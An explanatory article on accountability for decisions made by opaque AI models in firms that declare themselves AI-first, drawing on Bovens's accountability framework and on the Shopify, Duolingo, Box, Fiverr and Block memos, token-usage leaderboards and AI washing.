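# Corporate AI-first strategies and accountability for decisions made by opaque models

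## What is an opaque model, and what does it mean to answer for its decisions?

An AI-first company has a declared policy that its staff use artificial intelligence by default and need a reason to work any other way. Such a policy brings AI models into decisions that people used to make without them, such as whom to hire, whom to lend to, and which customer gets a refund. Many of these models are opaque, meaning that the people who use them, and often the people who built them, cannot fully explain an individual output. Somebody still has to answer for the decision, but it is often unclear who.

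Suppose a woman asks her bank for £12,000 to replace a van. The bank runs her details through a model, which returns a score of 540. The bank lends only above 580, so it refuses. She asks why. Her branch manager asks head office the same question, and some months later so does a regulator reviewing the bank's refusals. The applicant wants to know whether the bank has a fact wrong and what she could change. The manager, who has known the business for years, suspects that the score has missed something. The regulator wants to know whether the bank turns down people like her more often than it should, and whether anyone has checked. It would be true to tell them that her score was below the cut-off, but that wouldn't help any of them.

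### Written rules and learned models

Older lending software follows rules that a person wrote. Anyone can read a rule such as "refuse if monthly debt payments exceed 40% of income", argue with it, and find the committee that adopted it.

To build a learned model, by contrast, developers collect records of past loans, each with the facts the bank knew at the time and a label for whether the borrower repaid. They pick a mathematical form with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure then changes those numbers step by step to shrink the gap between the model's predictions and what the borrowers did. People make many choices in this process, such as which records to use, what counts as a default, and when to stop training, but nobody decides that a given parameter should be 0.37.

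Learned models can still be readable. In the simplest kind of credit model, the log-odds that a borrower repays are a sum, b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where each x is a fact about the applicant and each w is a learned weight. Because each fact adds its own term, the bank can list the terms and tell the van owner how much her two missed payments lowered the total. A large neural network has no such list. It passes the facts through many layers, each mixing the results of the one before, so the effect of a missed payment can depend on everything else in the application. With 30 inputs, there are 435 pairs and 4,060 triples that might interact, and a network can also respond to larger combinations.

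### Where the opacity comes from

Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), pulled apart three sources of opacity that people tend to lump together.

A model can be opaque because a company keeps its workings a trade secret, either to protect its business or to stop people from gaming the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives the example of judges in several US states who consulted risk scores for sentencing and parole. They did not fully understand how the tool calculated its probabilities, partly because the algorithm was proprietary.

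A model can also be opaque because the people who rely on it lack technical knowledge. Reading code or a model's specification is a specialist skill, and most of them don't have it. This is common even in firms that can afford experts. In a survey the Bank of England ran with the Financial Conduct Authority for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 46% of respondents had only a "partial understanding" of the AI they used, while 34% claimed a complete one, according to Financial Institutions News.

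The last source of opacity is the scale and form of the computation. Burrell argues that mathematical optimisation over a great many dimensions doesn't match the way people reason. One example is a network that recognises handwritten digits. A person might look for bars and loops, but the network doesn't work that way, and its internal weights don't correspond to any reason a person would give.

These kinds of opacity have different remedies. Disclosure fixes secrecy, and training or hiring fixes ignorance. Neither helps much with scale, because an expert who can see every parameter may still be unable to tell the van owner why she scored 540. Separate methods can produce an explanation after the fact, but how far to trust them is a hard question. When a bank calls its model a "black box", it helps to know whether the cause is secrecy, ignorance or scale. Somebody chose or tolerated the secrecy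 or ignorance. To some extent that is true of scale as well, since the bank could have used the readable sum but chose another model, presumably because it predicted better.

### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. AI researchers have since adopted this definition, which is narrower than the common use of "accountability" for almost anything admirable in an institution.

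Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but the parts apply to a bank with little change. The actor is the bank, or a person in it such as the head of credit. The forum might be a regulator, a court, an ombudsman or the bank's own board. Consequences range from fines and compensation to a ruined career. They need not actually follow, but Bovens insists that they be possible, because that separates being held to account from merely handing over information. Bovens found the word "sanctions" too narrow, since many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone but still get people redress.

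Several things that firms call accountability fail this test. A forty-page description of the model on the bank's website provides transparency, which can help a forum but doesn't create one. A switch that turns the model off gives head office control, but head office can use it without justifying anything. Helpline staff who read the van owner a script give her some explanation, but the bank faces no consequences if it is a bad one. The regulator's review passes because the head of credit must appear and answer questions, and may face a penalty.

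Forums also disagree about what a good answer is. An organisation answers to several forums at once, and each applies its own criteria, which Bovens calls the problem of "many eyes". Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that a statistical model may have a higher error rate for a whole group while the harm falls on one member of it. If the group is people with seasonal incomes, the bank has to work out whether it owes an account to her alone or to everyone whom the model exposed to the same risk.

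*Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) starts from Bovens's definition and concludes that an AI model cannot itself be the actor because AI systems have no legal personhood. The paper does suggest treating the system as a "proxy actor" for the purpose of an audit, with the reasons it generates as the account that auditors examine. It defends this by noting that a forum also judges people on the explanations they give, not on what went on in their heads. The parallel is weaker than it looks, because a forum can cross-examine a person and punish a false account, while a model has no job to lose and would not be affected by a fine.

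That leaves people and organisations to answer for the model's decisions, and opacity specifically undermines their ability to explain them. The head of credit can justify the decision to use the model, the tests that preceded it, and the cut-off of 580, but may be unable to explain why the applicant scored 540. In that case, the bank can only describe its policy to an applicant who asked about her own loan.

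### Responsibility, blame and liability

Accountability overlaps with three other ideas, and arguments about AI often slide from one to another.

Causal responsibility means having helped bring about an outcome. If the developers' records contained few borrowers with seasonal incomes, and the model scored the van owner low for that reason, the developers helped cause the refusal, whether or not they did anything wrong.

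Blame requires more than that. Cooper and colleagues draw on the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account, in which people deserve blame for a harm when they caused it and their action was faulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers also require that the person could have known what might happen and was free to act otherwise. A developer who had no way of knowing about the gap in the records therefore has an excuse. Opacity makes this excuse available more often, and some philosophers conclude that a machine can do harm for which no person is fairly responsible, a situation known as a "responsibility gap".

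Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm or put it right. It can fall on the bank even if no individual there was at fault. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, writing about computing and accountability in the 1990s, saw a danger in relying on liability alone. Once someone has been found to compensate the victim, no one else has to answer for the harm, whereas accountability applies to everyone who had a part in it. In Bovens's scheme, an order to pay damages is one of the consequences a forum may impose.

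The person who must account for a model's decision may have neither caused the harm nor been to blame for it. Cooper and colleagues note that an institution may choose someone because of their position, their ability to explain or their wealth. A head of credit who has never worked on the model can still be the right person to question about it.

### Who uses the model, and for what

The firm that uses a model is often not the firm that made it. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, calls the first a "deployer" and the second a "provider". In the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, a deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. A provider develops a system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. "Supplier" is a plainer word for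 provider, and it also covers a company that only sells access to a model. A bank that builds its own scoring system and puts it into service under its own name is both provider and deployer.

How much the model does by itself matters as much as who made it. The bank could put the same score to work in three ways:

- **It advises.** A credit officer sees the score next to the bank statements and the manager's note, and then decides.
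- **It decides, subject to approval.** The software drafts the refusal, and nothing goes out until an officer approves it. The officer is a *human in the loop*, a person who must approve an output before it takes effect.
- **It acts alone.** The refusal reaches the applicant within seconds. At most there is a *human on the loop*, who watches the running system and can step in, for instance if refusals suddenly double.

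An *agent* is an AI system that carries out actions, such as sending payments or changing code, rather than only giving advice. The term can mislead, because philosophers use it for beings that can bear moral responsibility, and being able to send a payment does not imply that capacity.

In the UK regulators' 2024 survey, about 55% of AI uses in finance involved some automated decision-making, according to Financial Institutions News. About 24% were semi-autonomous, with human oversight for critical or ambiguous decisions, and only 2% were fully autonomous. Those figures are two years old, and the use of AI agents has probably changed them. Firms also classified their own systems. An officer who approves every draft refusal without reading it counts as a human in the loop, even though the model is in practice making the decisions alone.

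### The problem of many hands

In 1996 Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computerized societies. The most cited is the problem of many hands, which is that when many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to find the one who should answer for it. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, describe this problem at four levels. Inside a software company, no single person makes all the decisions. Separate groups of engineers write separate modules, often on top of code from outside. The finished program depends on other programs, which may be unreliable. Where hardware is involved, investigators may struggle to tell whether the code, the machine or the connection between them failed. The standard example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Nancy Leveson and Clark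 Turner, who analysed the accidents, found software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, inflated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports, and thought it hard to blame any single person.

Machine learning increases the number of people involved in building and running a system. One group frames the task and gathers the data, another chooses the type of model, others train dozens of versions and keep the one that does best on a measure they picked, and another monitors it in use. Many teams also start from a general-purpose model trained by a large company, which is itself the work of many people. In finance, the people involved often include outsiders. Over half of the systems that matter most to UK financial firms involve AI from a third party, according to Declan Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026),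 which draws on the latest round of the UK regulators' survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026).

Opacity makes all this worse because it removes the usual way of tracing a harm to the person responsible. If the bank wrongly turns down the van owner because of a written rule, someone can find the rule and then its author, but if it relied on a neural network, the fault may lie in the records, the definition of default, the borrowed model or the cut-off, and each group involved can plausibly blame another. The model's expected error rate also provides a defence that written rules never offered. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%. As long as it performs as promised, its developers can describe any misdiagnosis as one of the errors they predicted. The bank can defend a wrong refusal in the same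 way. Cooper and colleagues still think that tracing such harms is a technical challenge people can meet. That seems right for the parts that leave records, such as who chose the data and who signed off the tests, but less certain for how those choices led to a particular score.

Bovens identifies four ways a forum can choose who answers when many people contributed to a decision. It can hold the organisation itself to account. It can start with the person at the top, who takes the blame in public and then calls subordinates to account in private. It can treat every member as answerable for the whole, which Bovens finds hard to square with modern ideas of guilt except in small bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge individuals by what each contributed. Bovens thinks this last option is morally far more adequate for handing out penalties, but it depends on knowing who did what and with what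 effect, and an opaque model hides the effect. Holding the organisation to account doesn't require this knowledge. A court could order the bank to compensate the van owner without learning whether the data team, the supplier or the committee that set the cut-off was at fault, in which case none of them would learn it either.

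## What do firms mean when they declare themselves AI-first?

The phrase "AI-first" began as a description of products. On an earnings call in April 2016, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that computing would move "from a mobile-first world to an AI-first world", as TechRadar's *Beyond smartphones* (2016) reported. Pichai (2016), in *This year's Founders' Letter*, told stockholders the same thing later that month and predicted that devices would fade into the background, leaving an intelligent assistant. In October, Pichai (2016), in *A personal Google, just for you*, used the phrase to introduce a phone and a home speaker with Google's Assistant. By 2017, Google's *Making AI work for everyone* described rethinking the company's products for AI, as it had once rethought them for phones. One result was a camera feature that could read a router's Wi-Fi password and log its owner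 in. Pichai gave no instructions about how Google's own staff should do their jobs.

The chief executives who took up the phrase in 2025 still compared AI-first with mobile-first, but their memos are mostly about how staff work. Luis von Ahn, who runs the language-learning app Duolingo, justified going AI-first by recalling the company's 2012 decision to build for phones first. That decision was about what customers would get, and mobile-first never meant that staff had to do their own work on phones.

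### Shopify's baseline expectation

Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the online-shop software company Shopify, sent staff a memo on AI in late March 2025. He posted it publicly in April because it was leaking and he expected the leakers to present it in bad faith. Tech Brew's *Why companies are declaring themselves ‘AI-first’* groups the memo with others that use the term "AI-first", though it notes that Lütke didn't use it. The grouping makes sense because Lütke made AI the default and asked anyone who wanted to work differently to give reasons.

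The memo's title describes "reflexive" use of AI as a baseline expectation, and its first rule describes effective use as "a fundamental expectation of everyone at Shopify". Lütke told staff they could try opting out, but he didn't expect that to work. AI was to dominate the prototype stage of every project. Performance and peer reviews would include questions about AI use, partly because Lütke thought many people gave up after one disappointing answer and would benefit from feedback. Staff were to teach themselves and share what they learned, including their failures. The rules also applied to Lütke and the other executives.

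Shopify's hiring rule drew the headlines, including *Shopify CEO tells employees to prove AI can't do jobs* (Nolan, 2025). Before a team asks for more people or resources, it must show why it can't get the work done with AI. Lütke suggested that teams imagine autonomous agents had already joined them.

This reverses the usual burden of justification. At a bank with the same rule, a head of credit who wanted another credit officer would have to show why a model couldn't do the job, even if nobody had shown that a model could do it well. Lütke didn't say what evidence would satisfy the test, only that the question could lead to "really fun discussions and projects".

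He based his case on what he had seen, writing that some of his best people had used AI to get "100X the work done", though he gave no measurements. Forrester's *What You Can Learn From Shopify’s CEO’s Memo On Workforce AI* praised the emphasis on learning from colleagues but advised other firms to use AI judiciously, not reflexively.

### Duolingo's constraints

Von Ahn's memo followed on April 28, 2025. He sent it to the whole company and posted it on LinkedIn, and a hostile blog post, Nuclear Monster's *Duolingo Re-confirms* (2025), reproduces nearly all of it. Von Ahn did use the term, and he set out five "constructive constraints", which Willison (2025) also excerpted:

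- Duolingo would gradually stop paying contractors for work that AI could handle.
- It would look for AI use when hiring.
- It would assess AI use in performance reviews.
- A team would get new headcount only if it couldn't automate more of its work.
- Most functions would have projects to change fundamentally how they work.

Duolingo's headcount and review rules closely resemble Shopify's. Shopify's rules include nothing like the contractor rule, which affected the workers who had the least say in it. Von Ahn also went further on processes, writing that minor changes to "systems designed for humans" would not be enough and that in many cases Duolingo would have to start from scratch.

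Von Ahn added that he would rather accept "occasional small hits on quality" than move slowly and miss the moment. This was the closest either chief executive came to discussing what happens when AI gets something wrong. He didn't explain what would count as a small hit or who would decide. In a language app, it might be a stilted sentence in a Spanish lesson, but a bank with the same attitude would be accepting that some loans would be wrongly refused.

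### Four kinds of declaration

Later announcements, with or without the slogan, have combined a rule for staff, a rule for hiring and budgets, a redesign of processes, and a message to investors.

| Firm | Rule for staff | Hiring and budgets | Redesign of processes | Message to investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopify, March 2025 | AI use expected of everyone and covered in reviews | Teams must show AI can't do the work | AI in every prototype | |
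| Duolingo, April 2025 | AI use assessed in reviews | No headcount for work a team can automate; fewer contractors | Some systems rebuilt from scratch | |
| Box, 2025 | Principles that reject "use it or else" | Savings go back into the business | Workflows redesigned around agents | |
| Fiverr, September 2025 | | About 250 jobs cut | New infrastructure, fewer layers of management | Profit target brought forward |
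| Meta, for 2026 | "AI-driven impact" a core expectation | | | |
| Block, February 2026 | | More than 4,000 jobs cut | "Smaller and flatter teams" | Letter to shareholders |

Box, which sells document-management software, gives the fullest account of a redesign. According to Every, its chief executive, Aaron Levie, was among the first to declare a company AI-first by memo. Box's *Becoming an AI-first company* defines the term as redesigning workflows rather than adding AI to existing ones. Its *AI-First Transformation* reports that staff proposed more than 100 possible agents and executives chose to focus on 15 to 25. One of the company's agents now handles half of incoming support questions without human help. Both documents are also marketing, since Box sells AI tools to firms that want to make the same change.

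Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, used the phrase "AI-first" to explain layoffs. Engadget's *Fiverr is laying off 250 employees to become an 'AI-first company'* (2025) quotes its founder, Micha Kaufman, defining such a company as leaner and faster, with a smaller team and far fewer layers of management. Kaufman told staff that "we don't need as many people to operate the existing business", according to Calcalist's *Fiverr cuts 250 jobs as CEO declares shift to AI-first strategy*. Fiverr also shared his letter to employees on its investor relations site, as PYMNTS's *Fiverr Lays Off 250 Employees and Pivots to ‘AI-Focused Infrastructure’* noted. Globes' *Fiverr to lay off 30% of workforce* reported that, along with the cuts, the company said it would reach its 25% target for adjusted operating profit in 2026, a year early.

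Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, clearly aimed its AI announcement at investors. Jack Dorsey, its chief executive, told shareholders in February 2026 that "intelligence tools" had changed how to build and run a company, and cut more than 4,000 of its more than 10,000 jobs. The shares rose more than 20% before the market opened, Kurtenbach (2026) reported. Dorsey predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year, according to Fortune (2026). But Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) noted that Block had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged. Outsiders can't easily tell how many of the jobs AI had made unnecessary and how many Block would have cut anyway.

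Investors may also have been part of the audience for the 2025 memos. Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Tech Brew that such declarations let executives signal to investors that they won't fall behind, and warn staff that change is coming fast. A chief executive can send that signal without changing how the firm makes any particular decision, so one can infer little from the label alone about what the firm's models do.

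### How firms measure compliance, and how staff game it

If a firm requires everyone to use AI, its managers need a way to check that they do. The simplest measure is whether someone has used a tool at all in a given period. Amazon aimed for at least 80% of its developers to use AI every week, according to the Miami Herald. A developer could presumably meet that kind of target by asking an AI tool one question a week.

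Counting tokens gives a finer measure. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, each about four characters long by OpenAI's estimate, so a short question takes about 30. An agent left running for hours can use many millions. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) describes the most famous count, a leaderboard that a Meta employee built independently. It tracked more than 85,000 colleagues, listed the top 250 and gave out titles such as "Token Legend". Total use passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per employee. The top user used 281 billion, which would cost more than $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens. Some employees ran agents for hours just to raise their numbers.

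The practice soon became known as "tokenmaxxing". Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, collected accounts of it. An engineer at Microsoft, which had run its own leaderboard since January, was worried about job security and didn't want to be seen using too little AI. The engineer asked the AI questions that the documentation already answered, had it build features only to throw them away, and gave it tasks that would have been faster by hand. Salesforce gave its developers a tool that showed the minimum they should spend, at one point $100 on one coding assistant and $70 on another. A second tool let them look up what colleagues spent, and some developers worked out the average and aimed slightly above it.

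This behaviour is easy to predict from the incentives. Employees might lose their jobs over a low token count, and they can inflate it at almost no expense to themselves because the company pays for the tokens. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) connects this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target. The target needn't be official. Amazon told staff that token counts would not affect their reviews, but several employees told the Financial Times they thought managers were watching anyway. They had some reason to think so. One Amazon employee told 404 Media of cheating on the company's leaderboard after managers complained that they weren't using AI enough.

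There is a reasonable case for measuring AI use, at least early on, because people rarely change their habits without a push and a firm can't know where AI helps until staff have tried it on many tasks. IBM's *What is tokenmaxxing?* describes the practice as a way for a company to crowdsource its best uses of AI. Gergely thinks the leaderboard Shopify had in 2025 worked well. The count was useful there because a person followed it up. Farhan Thawar, Shopify's head of engineering, asks the heaviest users what they are building. Shopify later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition, and it cuts off anyone whose spending suddenly jumps until they confirm that they meant it. This check has caught runaway agents and bugs in Shopify's systems.

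Other measures are tied more closely to the work. In 2026 Amazon replaced its token leaderboard with a count of "normalized deployments", meaning AI-assisted code that ships. Developers can't raise this count with throwaway prototypes, but they might still split one change into several, and shipped code can contain mistakes. Omnisend, a marketing software company, offers 2% to 4% raises to outstanding AI users, whom it judges by the time and money they save and by how many colleagues adopt their methods. Shopify's review questions depend on the opinions of colleagues, who can judge only the AI use they see.

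A usage figure doesn't measure whether anyone checked what the model produced. Engineers at Meta told Gergely that careless use of AI-generated code seemed to have caused some outages, and that at least one developer involved appeared more interested in volume than quality. This is hearsay from a few people, but such failures are to be expected when a firm rewards the amount of AI use. The leaderboard ranked people only by total usage, although Meta had better evidence. Colleagues could open the logs of each other's prompts, and those who did could see that people near the top were producing throwaway work.

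### What firms have taken back

Duolingo's memo caused an outcry, mostly among its users, some of whom deleted the app. *Duolingo CEO walks back AI-first comments* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that von Ahn wrote in May 2025 that he did not see AI as replacing employees and that Duolingo was hiring at the same speed as before. This was less of a reversal than it sounded, because the original memo had threatened contractors and had also promised that the aim was not to replace employees. Entrepreneur's *‘Continuing to Hire’* noted that von Ahn remained committed to being AI-first.

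In August, Duolingo's CEO told the New York Times that he "did not give enough context" in his AI memo, as quoted in *Duolingo CEO admits his controversial AI memo ‘did not give enough context’* (Coacci, 2025). He said that Duolingo had never laid off a full-time employee and didn't plan to, and that its use of contractors had always risen and fallen with its needs. He also insisted that the memo had not been controversial among staff.

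Von Ahn described staff reactions differently eight months later, in an April 2026 podcast. He recalled employees asking whether Duolingo wanted them to use AI for its own sake, according to *‘I’m not going to force you’* (Munis, 2026). The company had dropped AI use from performance reviews, and he now wanted to judge people on how well they did their jobs, with or without AI. The performance review rule is the only one of the five constraints that he clearly withdrew. None of his reported clarifications cancelled the rule on headcount.

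In a global survey by the software company WalkMe, which Munis also cites, more than a third of employees said they had skipped AI for some tasks because it would interrupt them or take longer. Under a strict rule on AI use, that sensible choice would count against them. IgniteTech, a business software company, laid off 80% of its staff for adapting to AI too slowly, and its chief executive, Eric Vaughan, told Fortune he would do it again, according to Coacci.

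The leaderboards didn't last long. Meta's came down in April 2026, two days after the technology news site The Information revealed it. Meta said the employee who built it had decided to take it down. Amazon shut its own, KiroRank, on May 29. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI", which was almost exactly what Duolingo's employees had asked about. Amazon said the leaderboard had achieved its purpose, but several employees told 404 Media they suspected the real reasons were cheating and cost.

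Cost has since become a concern. SemiAnalysis (2026), a newsletter on the chip and AI industries, describes tokenmaxxing as a trend that rose and fell within the first half of 2026. On an earnings call covered in Constellation Research's *CIOs see AI agents as journey, token budgets a concern*, Levie said that Box's customers now worry about token budgets as they deploy agents. Levie has also become more critical of his peers. Angelo (2026) reports that he wrote in May that chief executives are "uniquely prone to AI psychosis" because they are so far from the final part of the work, which AI leaves unfinished.

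By late 2026, the pressure to use AI remains, but several of the best-known firms have stopped celebrating how much they use it. In 2025, the consultant Adam Brotman told Tech Brew that within a year a company might feel silly announcing it was AI-first, because everyone would take that for granted. He was roughly right about the slogan, and Meta and Block pursued much the same policies under other names.

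### Who answers for the output

The Shopify and Duolingo memos create accountability in Bovens's sense, but only for the use of AI. Employees must account to their managers for how much they use it, and they can face consequences in a performance review or a headcount request. Neither Lütke nor von Ahn wrote anything about who checks an AI system's work, who may overrule it, or who explains a mistake to a customer. Lütke says the rules cover "everyone", so executives must use AI too, but this doesn't make them answerable for what it produces.

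A memo about working habits need not contain a full control policy, and these companies may well have one elsewhere. Duolingo's spokesperson told Ivanova in May 2025 that learning experts direct all AI-made content and that it must meet the company's quality standards. That at least identifies people who could be asked about a bad lesson. But the spokesperson was responding to criticism, whereas the chief executive had told staff in writing to move fast.

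At Box, which has published more detail, department heads are responsible for their teams' use of AI, though mainly for adoption and business results. "AI managers" under them look after the agents. Box's executive sponsors "drive accountability in execution", which in context means keeping projects on track. Box deliberately adapted its existing legal, security and purchasing checks instead of creating new approval bodies. For processes that an agent runs from start to finish, it recommends human oversight "rather than involvement", meaning that people monitor the process without taking part in each decision. It also lists questions that firms still have to settle, including how to judge an individual's performance when a person and an AI system both contributed to the work. A firm that can't answer that question will struggle to decide who should explain a bad result.

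Fiverr and Block both promised flatter organisations, but managers are often the people who know why a team did something and can be made to explain it. Removing them may speed up decisions, but it leaves fewer people to ask, each presumably responsible for more automated work.

In April 2026 a Duolingo spokesperson told Munis that AI tools assist the company's staff and "don't make decisions". In the talk *Teaching Engineers, Trusting AI*, Deitke (2026) describes how Duolingo redesigned its code review around a bot that rates the risk of proposed changes. The time to merge a change fell from 18 hours to 12 without an increase in defects. In the talk's subtitle, however, Deitke calls this "autonomous code review". If the bot's rating determines how closely a person reviews a change, the bot is making at least that decision. If a change it rated as safe broke the app, the problem of many hands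 would extend to the team that built the bot and the manager who approved its use.

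## Why do firms deploy AI so quickly?

In their AI-first memos, chief executives pushed staff to use AI but didn't say who would check its work. They had reasons to hurry. Moving fast might cut costs, put the firm ahead of its rivals and satisfy the board. If a model then makes a bad decision, part of the harm falls on a customer or job applicant who had no say in how quickly the firm deployed it.

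### Costs and learning

The most obvious reason is that AI can be cheaper than staff. Suppose a bank's credit officers cost it £10 in staff time per loan application, while an AI system costs £200,000 to set up and 50p per application to run. The bank saves £9.50 per application and recovers the set-up cost after about 21,000 applications. A small lender might need years to process that many, but a bank with 100,000 applications a year would need less than three months. A firm that rents a general-purpose model from a supplier usually pays much less up front and can break even sooner.

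*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) develops a general version of this comparison. Its model spreads the fixed cost of AI over the number of times a firm uses it, then adds the cost of risk for both AI and employees. The risks of AI are unreliability, legal trouble and damage to reputation, while those of employees include mistakes, absence and turnover. If the AI system's mistakes cost the bank £4 more per application than the officers' mistakes do, the bank breaks even only after about 36,000 applications. In the simplest version of the model, the firm gives the whole task to whichever option is cheaper, so a small fall in the price of AI can move all the work at once. The model is theoretical and doesn't provide evidence about real firms, but it may help explain why some change course so suddenly. It leaves out any mistake that the firm doesn't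 pay for.

Managers who have already spent heavily on AI have a further reason to cut costs. Business researcher Mark Ma studied hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by US public companies over five years. In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), Ma says that announcements of AI investment and AI-related job cuts rise together. Ma attributes this to pressure on managers to show a return on the investment, since cutting staff is a quick way to do it. Some companies cut jobs first to free up money for AI, before the AI could have taken over the work.

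Firms also say they need to use AI to find out what it is good for. Goldman (2025), in *Shopify is saying the quiet part out loud*, reports that Fiverr's chief executive, Micha Kaufman, told staff the company should learn to get more out of its existing resources before recruiting. A firm that starts early gets more practice, and some of what it learns may be hard for rivals to copy. But there is little evidence on how long such a lead lasts, and new models can make old lessons obsolete.

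How much a firm learns also depends on the feedback it gets. A developer whose AI-written code crashes may find out within minutes. A bank finds out which of its borrowers default, but rarely whether someone it refused would have repaid. The bank could use its scoring model for ten years without discovering that the model was wrong about the van owner.

### Boards, jobs and pay

Much of the evidence that boards push for speed comes from the consulting firm BCG's *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory* (2026), which surveyed 351 chief executives and 274 directors of companies with annual revenue of at least $100 million. Some 44% of respondents were based in the US, and 76% represented private companies. About 60% of the chief executives agreed that their board was rushing the company's AI transformation, and more than half wanted directors to better understand the gap between hype and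 reality. In written comments, some directors wanted more enthusiasm from chief executives, and one wished they would be "more bullish on the transformational potential".

BCG also reports that directors who were less sure of their AI knowledge were more likely to call the pace too slow, which it attributes partly to a fear of missing out. The evidence for this is thin. BCG's chart shows that 80% of directors "uncertain" of their AI knowledge called the pace too slow or inconsistent, but only 2% of directors, or about five people, put themselves in that category, so the 80% would be four people. Another finding is more relevant to accountability. Frustration with the pace was highest among respondents with a more permissive view of governance, so the people most eager to speed up also tended to want looser controls.

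BCG sells advice on AI, so it stands to gain from disagreements between executives and boards about AI. The survey also can't establish that boards were rushing, because a chief executive whose AI project is late has a reason to say that the board wanted it too soon.

Chief executives also appear to fear for their own jobs. Dataiku's *78% of CEOs Say AI Could Cost Them Their Job* (2026) reports a Harris Poll online survey of 900 chief executives in eight countries, at companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The survey ran in February and early March 2026. In the text, 80% say their job will be at risk by the end of 2026 if AI fails, up from 74% a year earlier, but the figure in the headline is 78%. The release also gives two figures, 62% and 67%, for the share of chief executives worldwide whose boards were pressing for measurable results from AI. Dataiku sells software for building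 and governing AI, so it benefits if executives worry about both.

Another BCG survey, which Rework summarises, found that only half of chief executives thought their position was at risk if AI didn't deliver. The surveys' wording and samples may explain the difference. Both measured chief executives' fears, not how many had lost their jobs over AI.

Pay and performance reviews add to the pressure. In BCG's survey, chief executives estimated that 35% of their evaluation depended on returns from AI, while directors put it at 27%. An executive who overestimates this share may hurry to meet a demand that the board never made. In a separate poll by Dataiku (2026), 85% of chief information officers expected their pay to depend on measurable AI results.

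In the poll of chief executives, the share confident in deploying AI agents at scale fell from 41% to 31% in a year, yet 83% still planned to have agents in full production in 2026. At least some executives must have planned to deploy systems they weren't confident about.

Rushing into AI along with rivals can be a sensible choice for an executive even if it is a poor one for the firm. An executive who waits while rivals succeed will look slow, but one who fails along with everyone else can say that the whole industry made the same mistake. Kaufman told Goldman that, after meeting many chief executives, he had "a sense that this is becoming the consensus".

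### What investors reward

In Dataiku's 2025 poll, 83% of chief executives said that AI affects investor confidence. However, research on share prices suggests that announcing AI plans does less for a firm's share price than executives might hope.

Researchers usually measure the effect of an announcement with an event study, which compares how a company's shares moved around the date of the news with an estimate of how they would have moved given the rest of the market. Fortune reports that Ma's team found an average return close to zero for AI-related layoffs. More than half of the reactions were negative or near zero. Announcements of AI investment didn't consistently raise share prices either. Block's shares jumped when it cut nearly half its staff, an exception that was very visible to other chief executives.

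A cruder count is consistent with this. CNBC followed 23 companies in the S&P 500 index that had linked layoffs to AI. By May 15, 2026, 13 of them were trading below their price on the day of the announcement, and their average fall was about 25%, according to Briefs. Salesforce was down about 32% and Nike about 35%. These are simple price changes over different periods, so they also reflect everything else that happened to the companies. Thirteen out of 23 is also close to an even split. The count doesn't support the idea that blaming AI for layoffs reliably lifts a share price, but it doesn't show that investors punish it either.

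Investors seem to care about how AI will affect a company's business. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) sorts shares by how strongly their prices move with AI-related gains and losses in the market. The shares most closely linked to AI earned higher returns, and the gap widened around releases of major new models, although much of it built up gradually. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examines share price falls around an AI-related market event on February 24, 2026. The sharpest were among service companies whose revenue AI most directly threatened. The paper presents this as exploratory, and only some of the unusual trading turned into large price falls.

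A chief executive in a threatened industry has reason to worry, but announcing an AI strategy won't remove the threat. Employers have blamed AI for 112,713 job cuts, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), which also reports that labour data cast doubt on that explanation.

### Claiming AI without having it

A firm that wants credit for AI quickly can claim to have AI that it doesn't. Regulators call this "AI washing", after "greenwashing", the practice of exaggerating a product's environmental benefits. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026), a study of AI washing in China, describes a surge in the number of listed companies mentioning AI to investors after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. These mentions weren't necessarily false, since many of the companies may have been using AI.

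In the US, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, treats false claims about AI as ordinary securities fraud. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) traces the SEC's cases. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid $225,000 and $175,000 respectively to settle charges that they had advertised AI capabilities they didn't have. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings. Later that year the SEC accused the former head of Kubient, an advertising technology company, of fabricating results for its AI product. He pleaded guilty in a separate criminal case, and a court sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

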